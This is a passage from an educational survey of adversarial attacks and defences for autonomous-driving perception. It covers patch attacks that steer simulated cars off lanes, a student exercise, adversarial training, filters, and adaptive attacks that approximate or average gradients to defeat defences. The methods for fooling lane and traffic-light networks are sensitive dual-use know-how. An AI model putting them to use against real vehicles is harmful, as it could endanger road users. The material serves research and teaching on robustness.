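*Highway Hijackers* (2024) is a more complete model for a student project, because its attack affects how a simulated car steers. Blazevic and colleagues, one of them a student at Graz University of Technology in Austria, built a car in MetaDrive, a simulator that can generate new road layouts. The car follows the chain described at the start, in seven steps: it takes an image, maps the lane probabilities, picks out lane points, converts them to a bird's-eye view, fits curves, calculates the centre offset and steers. The simulated camera takes each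 image at the size the network expects, so no detail is lost in resizing.

They tested four networks trained on photographs from the CULane dataset. SCNN and RESA were designed for lane detection, while ResNet-50 and ERFNet are general-purpose designs. The attack was white-box. As in the attack on LaneNet, the researchers drew a false lane map, this time meant to make the car steer right, and optimised a patch to make the network output that map. They adapted the patch attack from one in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library.

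They inserted the patch in two ways, into the camera stream and on the simulated road. For the camera stream, the software designed the patch after the car had driven 30 m and pasted it at the bottom of every later image. For the road, the car first drove the route without an attack, and the software designed a patch for the image taken at 60 m. The researchers then put a white rectangle on the road and repeated the drive, and the software replaced the rectangle with the patch in each image.

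Each method was tested in 100 scenarios with a target speed of 100 km/h. A scenario counted only if the car could complete it when not under attack. The attack succeeded if the car left the road, or if the software found fewer than two lane lines in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps (0.4 seconds).

| Network | Success, patch fixed in the image | Lateral deviation | Success, patch on the road | Lateral deviation |
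|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95% | 0.07 m | 98% | 0.00 m |
| ERFNet | 99% | 0.26 m | 21% | 2.71 m |
| RESA | 100% | 0.40 m | 67% | 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 100% | 0.00 m | 48% | 0.06 m |

Without an attack, the deviation was at most 0.22 m.

The success rates count both attacks that stopped the car and attacks that steered it off course. Every successful attack on ResNet-50 and SCNN made the car stop, because the network no longer found enough of the lane lines. ERFNet would look safest if ranked by success rate, because the patch on the road succeeded least often against it, but it also had the largest deviation, 2.71 m, which is enough to put a car in the next lane.

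The patch fixed in the image almost always worked, but it probably seldom steered the car off the road, because deviations of 0.26 m and 0.40 m are too small for that. Most of the successes against ERFNet and RESA were therefore probably also cases in which the network failed to detect the lane lines.

Three of the four networks were much harder to fool with a patch on the road. Blazevic and colleagues think this is because the patch was designed for a single image. Their explanation fits the dirty-patch experiments on OpenPilot, in which patches designed without predicting the car's movement did much worse. Blazevic and colleagues suspect that ERFNet depends more than the other networks on where the patch appears in the image, but they did not test this.

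The networks also made mistakes without an attack, because they were trained on real photographs but tested on simulated images. The paper doesn't state how many scenarios remained after the researchers excluded these failures, but the number can be inferred from the exact success rate for ResNet-50 with the patch on the road, which is 98.33%. With no more than 100 scenarios, only 59 successes out of 60 give that figure, so the car had probably failed in 40 of the 100 scenarios without an attack.

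The study did not test a plain or random patch as a control. This matters because an ordinary white line was enough to mislead some of the lane detectors that Sato and Chen tested. A student who repeats the experiment could add this control with little extra work.

*Highway Hijackers* includes no defence, but a follow-up from Graz, *Securing the Lane* (2025), tests random noise, blurring and adversarial training as defences, using the same simulator and networks. Noise and adversarial training greatly reduced the attack's success without lowering accuracy, while blurring helped less than the researchers had hoped. The adversarial training result is slightly surprising because Blazevic and colleagues had called its benefit questionable a year earlier.

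*Robust Perception at the Edge*, a master's thesis topic advertised by TU Graz, would involve both attacking and defending a small physical car. The student has to set up a repeatable patch attack, build defences that run on the car's small computer, and add a YOLO detector so that the car gives less weight to implausible lane lines. The thesis should report the attack success rate, the sideways error, how many times per kilometre a person has to take over, and the processing time. Processing time matters because a defence that slows down the steering could make the car less safe.

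### A complete exercise

The exercise below combines the traffic lights from the Nanyang projects, the attacks from Li's homework, and the Graz rule of counting only cases that worked before the attack. Everything takes place in image files.

Students first cut the labelled lights out of a public dataset such as BSTLD and train a small network to classify them as red, yellow, green or off. Successive frames from one drive are almost identical, so they should all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the model is partly tested on images that are nearly the same as ones it was trained on.

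**2. Students measure the model's accuracy without an attack.** They measure each colour separately, since an average can hide poor results on a rare class. They also test the model with random noise of the size they plan to use in the attack. If noise alone makes the model classify many red lights as green, a later success is weak evidence that the attack itself works.

**3. Attack it.** They use FGSM and PGD to turn red into green, starting at ε = 0 and increasing it in small steps. PGD's steps must be long enough in total to reach the limit ε, which they were not in the robot experiment described earlier. The success rate is

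attack success rate = red lights that the attack turns green / red lights that the model read correctly before the attack

Students should record red lights that become yellow or "off" separately, because these errors would have different effects on a car.

**4. Students add a defence.** They might train the model on attacked images or add random noise before classification. They then repeat step 2, because a defence can make the model worse at reading ordinary lights. They also measure how much longer each image takes to process.

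**5. Attack again.** The students mount an adaptive attack, computing new perturbations for the defended model with the defence included in the calculation. If the defence adds random noise, they average the gradient over many noisy copies of each image. Reusing the perturbations from step 3 would only test whether an attack designed for the original model still works on the defended one.

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 red lights, and the students get these results:

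| | Original model | Defended model, old perturbations | Defended model, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read correctly without an attack | 950 | 900 | 900 |
| Turned green by the attack | 760 | 90 | 450 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 10% | 50% |

The attack still works half the time with the new perturbations. A student who stopped after the middle column would miss this and report that the defence had cut the success rate from 80% to 10%. Even when there is no attack, the defended model misreads 50 more red lights than the undefended one.

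The formula in step 3 avoids another common mistake. Li's sample code for testing attacks on several models counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, even when the model would have misread the image anyway. In the last column, this would add the 100 red lights that the defended model already got wrong, and the success rate would seem to be at least 55%.

For a lane version, students could follow the same five steps in MetaDrive. They would measure lateral deviation as well as success, count stops and lane departures separately, and include a plain patch as a control.

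### What do students learn from this?

There is very little evidence of how much students learn from these courses. None of the courses described here reports testing students' skills before and after. Marks show how well students completed an assignment, but not how much of the skill they already had or whether a lab teaches more than a lecture.

The project led by NJIT, Rutgers and Temple may provide better evidence. According to NJIT, the researchers will collect feedback from students and instructors over three years and work with Yu Wang, a Temple professor who specialises in evaluating education. They expect it to be hard to deal with students' differing backgrounds and find the right level of technical detail. NJIT reports no results from this evaluation. Shi says students are increasingly curious about the subject, but this is an instructor's impression and doesn't show how skilled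 they are.

Feedback forms alone would not settle the question either, because students can enjoy a lab without learning to judge a defence. A more direct test would be to show students the first two columns of the table above and ask them what is missing, both before and after the course.

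## Does training on attacked images protect a model?

Adversarial training, which three of the courses teach, means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. It makes small perturbations less harmful, but the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary images and may still fail when an attack is larger or of a different kind. Researchers have tried it on steering networks and complete driving models, with mixed results. Defensive distillation, an older method that also changes how the model learns, looked very effective until Carlini and Wagner broke it.

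### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on N images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each image:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ [maximum over δᵢ of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)], with no value in δᵢ larger than ε

Researchers call this a min–max problem. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's part, and the minimum outside is the developer's. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For a network that classifies cropped pictures of traffic lights, the loop looks like this:

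1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, for example 64.
2. Run ten PGD steps on each picture to raise the loss for its correct colour, staying within ε.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures with their correct labels, so an attacked red light still counts as red.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

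The last step matters because a perturbation computed for the old weights may no longer be the most harmful one for the new weights. If a developer attacks the training set once and keeps reusing those images, the model mostly learns to resist attacks on its old weights.

The same loop trains a lane segmenter, but the label is a map of the correct class for every pixel. PGD raises the average loss over all pixels, and the developer then trains the network to produce that map from the attacked image.

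That average may not reflect the errors that affect steering well. If lane lines cover 3% of the pixels, the other 97% are background, and the easiest way for PGD to raise the loss may be to add false lines at the roadside, which hardly affect the car. The developer can give more weight to the pixels around the car's own lane, or make the attack target the sideways position of the detected lines, as Sato and Chen did.

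### Eleven passes instead of one

For each batch, training normally needs one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair of passes. Ten steps bring the total to eleven pairs, so a ten-hour training run would take roughly 110 hours. Using FGSM in step 2 needs only two pairs, or about 20 hours, but it trains the model on a weaker attack.

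The time needed to train on attacked images is a serious obstacle for large models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, worked with UniAD, a driving model that turns camera images into a planned path. With five attack steps per batch, one pass through the training data took a day, and the model's original training had taken 20 passes. They therefore started from the finished model and trained it on attacks for only three passes. Two more passes would have reduced its planning error under attack by just 0.04 m.

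The developer does all of this extra work during training. The resulting network is no larger than before and takes no longer on each image in the car, an advantage over defences that process every image first.

### What the model gives up

The linear red-and-green model from earlier shows why accuracy on ordinary images tends to fall. It has 1,000 weights of +0.05 or −0.05, so their absolute values sum to 50. An attack can reduce the model's margin by at most ε times this sum, which is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 when ε is 0.05. Adversarial training therefore favours keeping this sum small.

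Suppose it sets 900 weights to zero and increases the size of the other 100 to 0.15. The sum falls from 50 to 15. But the 900 discarded inputs each carried a little evidence about the colour, so the margin without an attack also falls, say from 2.0 to 1.2. A positive margin means that the model reads the light as red:

| | Original model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without an attack | 2.0 | 1.2 |
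| Margin after FGSM with ε = 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| Margin after FGSM with ε = 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Inputs a patch has to change across their full range to produce green | 41 | 9 |

The trained model withstands the attack used in training but fails when ε doubles. It is also easier to fool with a patch than before, because each remaining input has three times as much influence. Real networks are far more complicated and don't necessarily become weaker against patches. But training with a limit on how much each pixel can change gives no protection against an attack that can change a few pixels by any amount.

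There is little evidence on patches. *Talk Proposal* (2019), a plan for testing attacks in the CARLA driving simulator, said it was unclear whether adversarial training could defend against ShapeShifter, a printed pattern that makes a detector misread a stop sign. In Graz's 2025 comparison of defences, however, adversarial training made patches much less successful against lane detectors.

The image an attack starts from can also affect how well adversarial training protects a model. Most attacks start from a picture much like those in the training data, such as a real traffic sign. *DARTS* (2018) introduced attacks that can start from any image, for example a logo, and make a classifier report a traffic sign. These attacks did better than ordinary ones against sign classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which had covered small changes to signs but not images of other things.

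### Four attacks on a small traffic-light classifier

Wan and colleagues (2020) attacked traffic-light classifiers in four ways that show how much an ε limit doesn't cover. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Wan's team trained VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers, on 477 simulated images from CARLA to tell red, yellow and green lights apart.

| Attack | What it does to the image | Does PGD training within ε prepare the model for it? |
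|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Starts from an image the model misreads and moves it towards the original | Only for changes that stay within ε |
| Carlini–Wagner | Searches for the smallest change that works | Only for changes that stay within ε |
| One-pixel | Changes a single pixel by any amount | No |
| Spatial | Rotates or shifts the picture | No |

A slight rotation can replace bright pixels with dark ones along the edge of a lamp, a far larger change than ε allows. One-pixel attacks can also be effective, and *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) cites an experiment in which they fooled three networks on 71% of the images tested.

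The success rate of a boundary or Carlini–Wagner attack means little unless the size of the change to the image is limited. Without a limit, both attacks can keep enlarging the change until the model fails, so even a defended model may fail every time. It is more useful to measure how much larger the change must be to fool the defended model than the undefended one.

With 477 images, any result would also be imprecise. If a fifth were used for testing, there would be about 32 per colour, and a success rate of 50% on red lights would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Pavlitska and colleagues add that Wan and colleagues used no detector and no real photographs. The results are therefore better evidence about the classifier than about the danger at a junction.

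### Protecting the network that steers

In a system of several networks, a developer can save effort by training only the weakest one on attacks. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, looked for the weakest network in a car simulated in CARLA. One network turned the camera image into a lane map, and a second used the image and the map to predict a steering angle.

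The thesis compares white-box, digital FGSM and PGD attacks on each network. Both attacks were limited in how much they could change each pixel value. In one variant, the steering network also received the image altered to fool the lane network. The closed-loop tests measured how often the car failed and how soon.

Attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, but the lane network had to be attacked with much larger perturbations to do similar harm. On recorded images, perturbations that followed the gradient increased the steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

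One likely reason is that an attack on the steering network directly targets the steering output. An attack on the lane network affects steering only through the lane map, and the steering network can partly make up for a bad map because it also uses the camera image. The thesis does not establish whether this is the cause.

Adversarial training of the steering network alone made it much less sensitive to both attacks and consistently improved safety in the closed-loop tests. The improvement in driving is encouraging, but the attacks on the steering network were digital and of the same kind it had trained against. The result also doesn't directly apply to the version of OpenPilot that Sato and colleagues attacked, because its steering came from a conventional controller with no weights to train.

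Deng and colleagues had less success with networks that predict a steering angle straight from the camera image. They trained new models on images generated with the attacks they were testing. This training reduced the success of only two of the five attacks: the multi-step version of FGSM, which was already the weakest, and an attack that searches for a small perturbation for each image separately. It did not adequately protect the models against a universal perturbation or against two attacks that used a second neural network to generate perturbations.

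The size of the changes may be part of the reason. The multi-step FGSM attack used an ε of 0.01, while the generated perturbations could change a value by up to 0.3, thirty times as much. Deng and colleagues also describe adding attacked images to the training data, but they don't say whether they computed new ones after every update. If they didn't, the model would have been trained less on attacks against its current weights.

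In the University of Tartu master's thesis *Using Adversarial Defense Methods to Improve the Performance of Deep-Neural-Network-Controlled Automatic Driving*, Camara (2022) trained the steering network of a small real car on FGSM images to help it cope with unfamiliar lighting rather than attacks. Camara concludes that the car drove better and that developers could spend less time collecting data in different lighting. If that holds for larger cars, adversarial training may be worthwhile even where attacks are rare.

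### Training a complete driving model

Zhang and colleagues tried to protect two models, UniAD and VAD, whose parts perform different tasks. UniAD's parts track other road users, map the road, predict movements, estimate which space will be occupied, and plan the car's path. Ordinary adversarial training alters only the camera image. Zhang and colleagues also added perturbations to the data passed between the parts, so that each part was trained on bad input from the one before it.

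They computed all these perturbations to raise one total loss:

total loss = Σ Wⱼ · Lⱼ

where Lⱼ is the loss of part j and Wⱼ its weight. Every 100 batches, the software raised the weight of parts whose loss was falling more slowly than average and lowered the others. The reported weights stayed close to 1, between 0.98 and 1.02, so this adjustment was slight.

The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds. "Ordinary" covers four versions of adversarial training that alter only the image. AutoAttack is a package of several strong attacks.

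| Attack | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, module-wise | VAD, undefended | VAD, ordinary | VAD, module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.38–1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14–1.28 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30–1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30–1.37 | 0.94 |
| PGD | 2.43 | 1.99–2.28 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20–1.33 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15–2.68 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42–1.48 | 1.24 |

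For UniAD, the module-wise method reduced the error under PGD by 0.71 m but increased it by 0.20 m when there was no attack. Ordinary training looked better against FGSM, but much of that advantage disappeared under stronger attacks, so someone who tested only with FGSM would have chosen the wrong defence.

The case for adversarial training is much weaker with VAD. In every row, VAD did worse with ordinary adversarial training than with no defence. The module-wise method reduced its error under PGD by 0.04 m but increased it by 0.35 m without an attack, which is a bad trade-off because a car is almost never under attack.

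The VAD figures are also odd because the defended model planned better under FGSM and PGD than on unaltered images, which shouldn't happen if the attacks were effective. The attacks maximised the total loss, so they may have harmed other parts of the model more than its path planning. The figure for unaltered images may also be wrong. In the road-map experiments described earlier, VAD's planning error rose almost fivefold. Those experiments used other scenes, but the gap suggests that PGD was a weak test of VAD here.

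Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence, which altered data passed between the model's parts as well as the image. The most damaging attack targeted the planned path. The defence reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 m to 2.5 m. An error of 2.5 m could still put a car in the next lane. However, an attacker would need access to the car's software to alter the data inside the model.

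Both models then drove in CARLA while a universal perturbation altered the camera images. The driving score is out of 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Model | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| VAD | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 or 26.9 |

The attack barely affected UniAD, so there was little for the defence to restore. For VAD, the paper gives two scores, 35.4 in its table and 26.9 in the text. The defence almost cancelled the attack if the higher score is correct, but did very little if the lower one is. The comparison also leaves out how the defended models drove without an attack, which is the missing result a carmaker would most want, given the larger planning errors on unaltered images.

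The defence reduced UniAD's planning error by an average of 0.15 m under ordinary disturbances such as snow, frost and low contrast. This fits Camara's finding on lighting, although neither study shows how the method would handle the shadows and worn markings that mislead lane detectors.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation tries to make a classifier robust without showing it any attacked images. It changes how the classifier turns its logits, the raw scores z, into probabilities, by dividing them by a number T called the temperature:

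probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, for example T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, such as 0.88 for red and 0.12 for green.
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as labels instead of a plain "red".
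4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network in the car.

The more gradual labels were meant to teach the second network a smoother function, so that small changes to the image would have less effect. In tests by the method's inventors, the success rate of the attacks known at the time fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

Much of this protection came from numerical rounding. To give red a probability of 0.88 at T = 100, the network must make the logit for red 200 higher than the logit for green, compared with 2 higher at T = 1. The margin stays at 200 when the temperature is set back to 1, so the probability of green falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and all its slopes also become zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged.

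A network trained with defensive distillation is still easy to fool. An attacker only has to use the margin between the logits, which changes with the image as it did before the defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack does this with a penalty that compares logits instead of probabilities. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* recounts that they published their three attacks after defensive distillation appeared. The attacks succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried, with or without the defence.

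*Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (December 2017) already cited the finding that distillation doesn't work. Distillation still appears in the driving literature, and *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) has a column for distillation and certified defences in its comparison of earlier work. Students can also learn about the attack without learning about the defence that prompted it. University of Idaho's *Lecture 6 Evasion Attacks against ML Models* (2020) explains the penalty on logits in detail as a "margin loss".

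Steering networks have no class probabilities to soften, so Deng and colleagues adapted the method. They trained a second network to match the first one's steering angle and also the values in its last hidden layer:

loss = average of [λ · (difference between the hidden layers) + (difference between the steering angles)]

They tried seven values of λ, from 0.01 to 10. Like their adversarial training, this made only the multi-step FGSM attack and the search on individual images less successful. The rounding problem that hid the gradient in classifiers can't explain any protection here, because there are no probabilities to round to zero.

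## Does filtering the image remove the attack?

A filter changes each camera image before the network processes it, to remove the perturbation but keep the traffic lights and lane lines. Students often try filters because they take a few lines of code and don't require retraining the network. Filters can remove some faint, fine-grained perturbations from image files, but in most tests on lane detectors they failed against patterns that an attacker could put on a real road. An attacker who knows about a filter can also often design an attack that still works.

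### How the common filters work

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel value, with a typical size given by the standard deviation σ. If an attacked image lies in a small region of images that the network misreads, the noise could move it back out. This doesn't work on the linear red-and-green model from earlier, because the noise typically shifts its margin by only 0.08, too little to undo FGSM's shift of 2.5.

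Blurring replaces each pixel value with an average of the values around it. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8, the changes cancel out. If it raises a whole area by 8, the blurred area is still 8 levels brighter. Median blur uses the middle value instead of the average, which removes anything that fills less than half of the filter's window, and that can include lane lines. With the earlier example camera, a 10 cm wide line covers about 7 pixels at 15 m, so a 15-pixel window would erase it.

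JPEG compression represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most, so it may remove a grainy perturbation but leave a broad stain.

Random resizing changes the image's size and position, so a perturbation designed for exact pixel positions may stop working. This suits traffic-light classifiers, since a red light is still red after it moves. It is less suitable for steering networks, because moving or rotating the road in the image changes the correct steering angle. Deng and colleagues left random cropping and rotation out of their tests on these networks for this reason.

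A learned denoiser is a second network that redraws the image. One type, the autoencoder, compresses the image into a short description and rebuilds it from that. Another, the diffusion model, removes noise in many small steps. Both learn from ordinary images, so they tend to remove patterns that ordinary images don't contain. A dirty road patch is difficult to remove because it imitates real dirt.

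### Rounding the colours

Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer colour levels. A normal image has 256 levels per colour (8 bits). With 3 bits, only eight levels remain, and each replaces a band of 32 old ones. Suppose the filter changes every value to the middle of its band, and an attacker adds 8 to two pixel values:

| Original value | Original after rounding | Attacked value | Attacked value after rounding | Change the network receives |
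|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 88 | 80 | 0 |
| 93 | 80 | 101 | 112 | 32 |

The rounding erases the change to the pixel that started at 80, because 88 is still in the band from 64 to 95. The pixel that started at 93 crosses into the next band, so its change becomes four times as large.

If the original values are spread evenly across the bands, a change of 8 levels crosses a boundary a quarter of the time, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 32. The average change is still 8, so rounding would barely weaken an attack on a linear model. Rounding can work better where a large area has nearly the same colour and that colour is far from a boundary. But a stain 40 levels brighter than the asphalt always falls in a different band, because each band is only 32 levels wide.

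### Comparing the answers before and after

Feature squeezing uses filters to detect an attack instead of removing it. The software runs the network on the original image x and on a filtered copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ by more than a threshold T:

|f(x) − f(filter(x))| > T

For example, a classifier might give red a probability of 0.88 on an ordinary image and 0.85 after filtering. On an attacked image, the probability might be 0.38 before filtering and 0.80 after. A threshold of 0.2 on the change in probability would flag only the attacked image.

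Deng and colleagues tested this on three steering networks, filtering the images with 4-bit colour and a small median blur. With a threshold of 0.05 on the steering scale from −1 to 1, the detector caught 78% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary ones. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught almost every attack but flagged up to 40% of ordinary images. OpenPilot processes 20 images a second, so even a 5% error rate would give it about one false alarm per second.

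The detector also misses any attack that survives the filter, because the outputs for the original and filtered images are then wrong in the same way. An attacker can try to achieve this by minimising the sum of the losses for the two images. Deng and colleagues mention an existing attack that gets past feature squeezing, but they did not run it. It took 20 to 30 seconds per handwritten digit, which they considered too slow for use against a moving car. That objection doesn't apply to a poster or a universal perturbation, because the attacker can compute either one in advance.

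### Why two lane studies disagree

In the Graz study *Securing the Lane*, Gaussian noise made patch attacks on four lane-detection networks much less successful, but the results for blur were disappointing. Sato and colleagues tested five filters against the dirty road patch on OpenPilot, and their results were much more discouraging.

They tried each filter at several strengths:

- JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 down to 1
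- colour depths from 7 bits down to 2
- Gaussian noise with σ from 0.001 to 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1
- median blur with windows 5 to 20 pixels wide
- four autoencoders trained on real driving images

For each filter setting, the researchers measured how often the attack succeeded and how often, without an attack, the car stayed in its lane. Settings strong enough to weaken the attack also disrupted normal driving. At settings that left normal driving unharmed in every scenario, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

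Differences between the attacks may explain part of the disagreement. In the earlier Graz study, Blazevic and colleagues designed each patch for a single image. If the patches in *Securing the Lane* were also designed this way, they may have depended on details that noise disrupts. The dirty road patch was optimised to withstand blur and changes of position, so it was more likely to survive a mild filter.

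The models also differ in that OpenPilot's network passes information from each image to the next, while the standard versions of Graz's four networks do not. This might help OpenPilot's network average out random noise while the patch stays in view, but neither study tested whether the difference matters.

The tests also measured different things. *Securing the Lane* reports that accuracy did not fall, while Sato and colleagues checked whether the car stayed in its lane. Sato and Chen found that accuracy under attack is a poor guide to steering. In the earlier Graz tests, most successful attacks made the car stop because the network no longer detected the lane lines. Noise may be better at restoring missing lines than at straightening bent ones.

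The negative result is the stronger evidence because the dirty patch beat the filters without being redesigned for them, and an attacker who redesigned it should do at least as well. The Graz result would also need to hold against patches designed with the noise included.

### Shadows, stop signs and the car ahead

Another test on lane detectors supports the negative result. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses sunlight through gaps in a canopy to cast bright stripes on the road. Three lane networks detected the stripes as lane lines. In a controlled outdoor test, the stripes led a car running OpenPilot 0.9.5 into cardboard barriers.

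The researchers then applied filters to images in which the attack had worked. Gaussian noise and median blur almost never removed the false line. Reducing colour depth to 4 to 5 bits removed it in about 10% to 18% of cases. JPEG compression worked best, removing it in 39% to 45% of cases, but only at the lowest quality setting, which visibly damages the image. At quality settings of 30 and above, which are more suitable for driving, compression typically removed the line in fewer than 25% of cases. The false line is about as wide and bright as a real one, so a filter strong enough to erase it would probably erase real lines too.

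Filters look more useful in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That study tested a YOLOv8 detector on stop signs and OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, but it did not test traffic lights or lane lines. The table shows mean average precision for the stop signs and the average distance error under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A positive error means the car ahead seems further away than it is.

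| Filter | Stop signs, FGSM | Stop signs, sticker-like pattern | Distance error, car within 20 m | Distance error, car 60–80 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.89 | 34 m | 8 m |
| Median blur | 0.85 | 0.90 | 26 m | 2 m |
| Fewer colour levels | 0.74 | 0.89 | 29 m | 1 m |
| Random changes, such as resizing | 0.76 | 0.87 | 5 m | −21 m |
| Diffusion model | 0.98 | 0.94 | 5 m | −4 m |

Median blur helped against FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly, but barely helped against the sticker-like pattern. This fits the lane results, since such patterns are designed to survive printing and changes in viewpoint.

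Filtering the image with random changes seems to have solved the distance problem at close range, but most of the remaining error probably comes from the filter itself. When Chen and colleagues added only random noise, the model's average error without a filter was 0.3 m or less. With random changes, the error was 4.5 m within 20 m and −24 m at 60 to 80 m. A car 70 m ahead would seem to be 46 m away, which could make the system brake for no reason.

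The diffusion model gave the best results overall but took one to two seconds per image. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 to 60 m in that time. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, a large part of the 50 milliseconds OpenPilot has to process each image.

Chen and colleagues prefer adversarial training because it adds no processing time in the car. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34 m to 6 m. But training only on the sticker-like pattern lowered the stop-sign detector's score against FGSM from 0.73 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained models on a fixed set of attacked images instead of computing new attacks for each model, so these results may overstate the protection.

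### Attacks that include the filter

An adaptive attack treats the filter and the network as one model. Some filters seem to prevent this by hiding the gradient, which is called gradient masking. When a filter rounds a pixel value of 88 to 80, a tiny change to the input doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which stops FGSM even though many perturbations would still fool the network. Defensive distillation had a similar flaw.

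The attacker can get around this by approximating the filter's gradient:

1. Apply the real filter and run the network on the filtered image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the filtered image.
3. Pretend that the filter changed nothing, and use this gradient to take a PGD step on the unfiltered image.
4. Repeat with the new image.

This often works because a usable filter leaves the image looking much the same. In the rounding example, a few steps would raise the pixel at 93 past the boundary at 96, and the network would then receive 112. The pixel at 80 can't reach the boundary if ε is 8, but others can. The same approximation works for JPEG compression. A learned denoiser may not need one, because it is a neural network and the software can usually compute gradients through it.

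Random filters need a different solution, since the gradient changes each time the filter runs. The attacker averages it over K runs:

average gradient = (1/K) · Σ ∇ₓL(filterₖ(x), y)

Averaging 50 runs makes the random part of the gradient about seven times smaller. This is expectation over transformation again, with the defender's noise as one more variation to average over.

The reports of the filter tests on the dirty patch, the shadow stripes and the stop signs don't describe any attack redesigned to get past the filter. Xu and colleagues did measure the effect of such a redesign on another defence, a small network that checks whether detected lane lines are real. The network caught 96% of attacks with a limit on each pixel's change, but only 90% when the attacker took the check into account. That is still good protection, so adapting the attack doesn't defeat every defence.

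### Checks for a false sense of security

A defence can score well simply because the attack was weak or broken. Students can check for this as follows:

- Compare the attack with random noise of the same size. If noise does more harm, something is probably wrong with the attack. In the stop-sign tests by Chen and colleagues, random noise lowered the undefended detector's score to 0.70, while Auto-PGD left it at 0.95. The noise may have been larger, but high scores against such a weak attack say little about a defence.
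- Give PGD more steps and several random starting points. If the success rate is still rising, the attack hasn't finished. If PGD does worse than FGSM at the same ε, its settings are probably wrong.
- Raise ε to its maximum. The attacker can then replace a red light with a picture of a green one, so the success rate should approach 100%.
- Inspect the gradient. If it is zero for most images, the defence may only be hiding it.
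- Try perturbations made for another model. If they work better than a white-box attack on the defended model, the white-box attack is missing something.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works, because a better attack may still exist.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, however clever the attacker is. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls randomised smoothing the strongest method of this kind. It also starts by adding Gaussian noise, but lets many noisy copies vote. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure for a classifier:

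1. Make many copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Classify every copy and choose the most common answer.
3. Use a statistical test to find a share p that this answer's true share almost certainly exceeds.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.977 becomes about 2. No perturbation smaller than R, using the L₂ measure from the Carlini–Wagner attack, can change the winning answer. A small perturbation barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't change many votes.

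A 32 × 32 pixel colour picture of a red light has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.977, then R is 0.5. Spread evenly over all the values, that allows a change of about 0.009 each, or 2.3 levels out of 255. A change of 8 levels to every value is outside the guarantee. The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, so if the model misreads the original picture, its wrong answer can still be certified.

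Smoothing reduces accuracy and takes time. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. Certifying one image typically takes tens of thousands of runs of the network, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026). At 20 milliseconds per run, 10,000 runs take over three minutes. Lin and colleagues cut the computation almost tenfold, and by up to 494 times on small devices, but they tested their method on general photo collections rather than road scenes.

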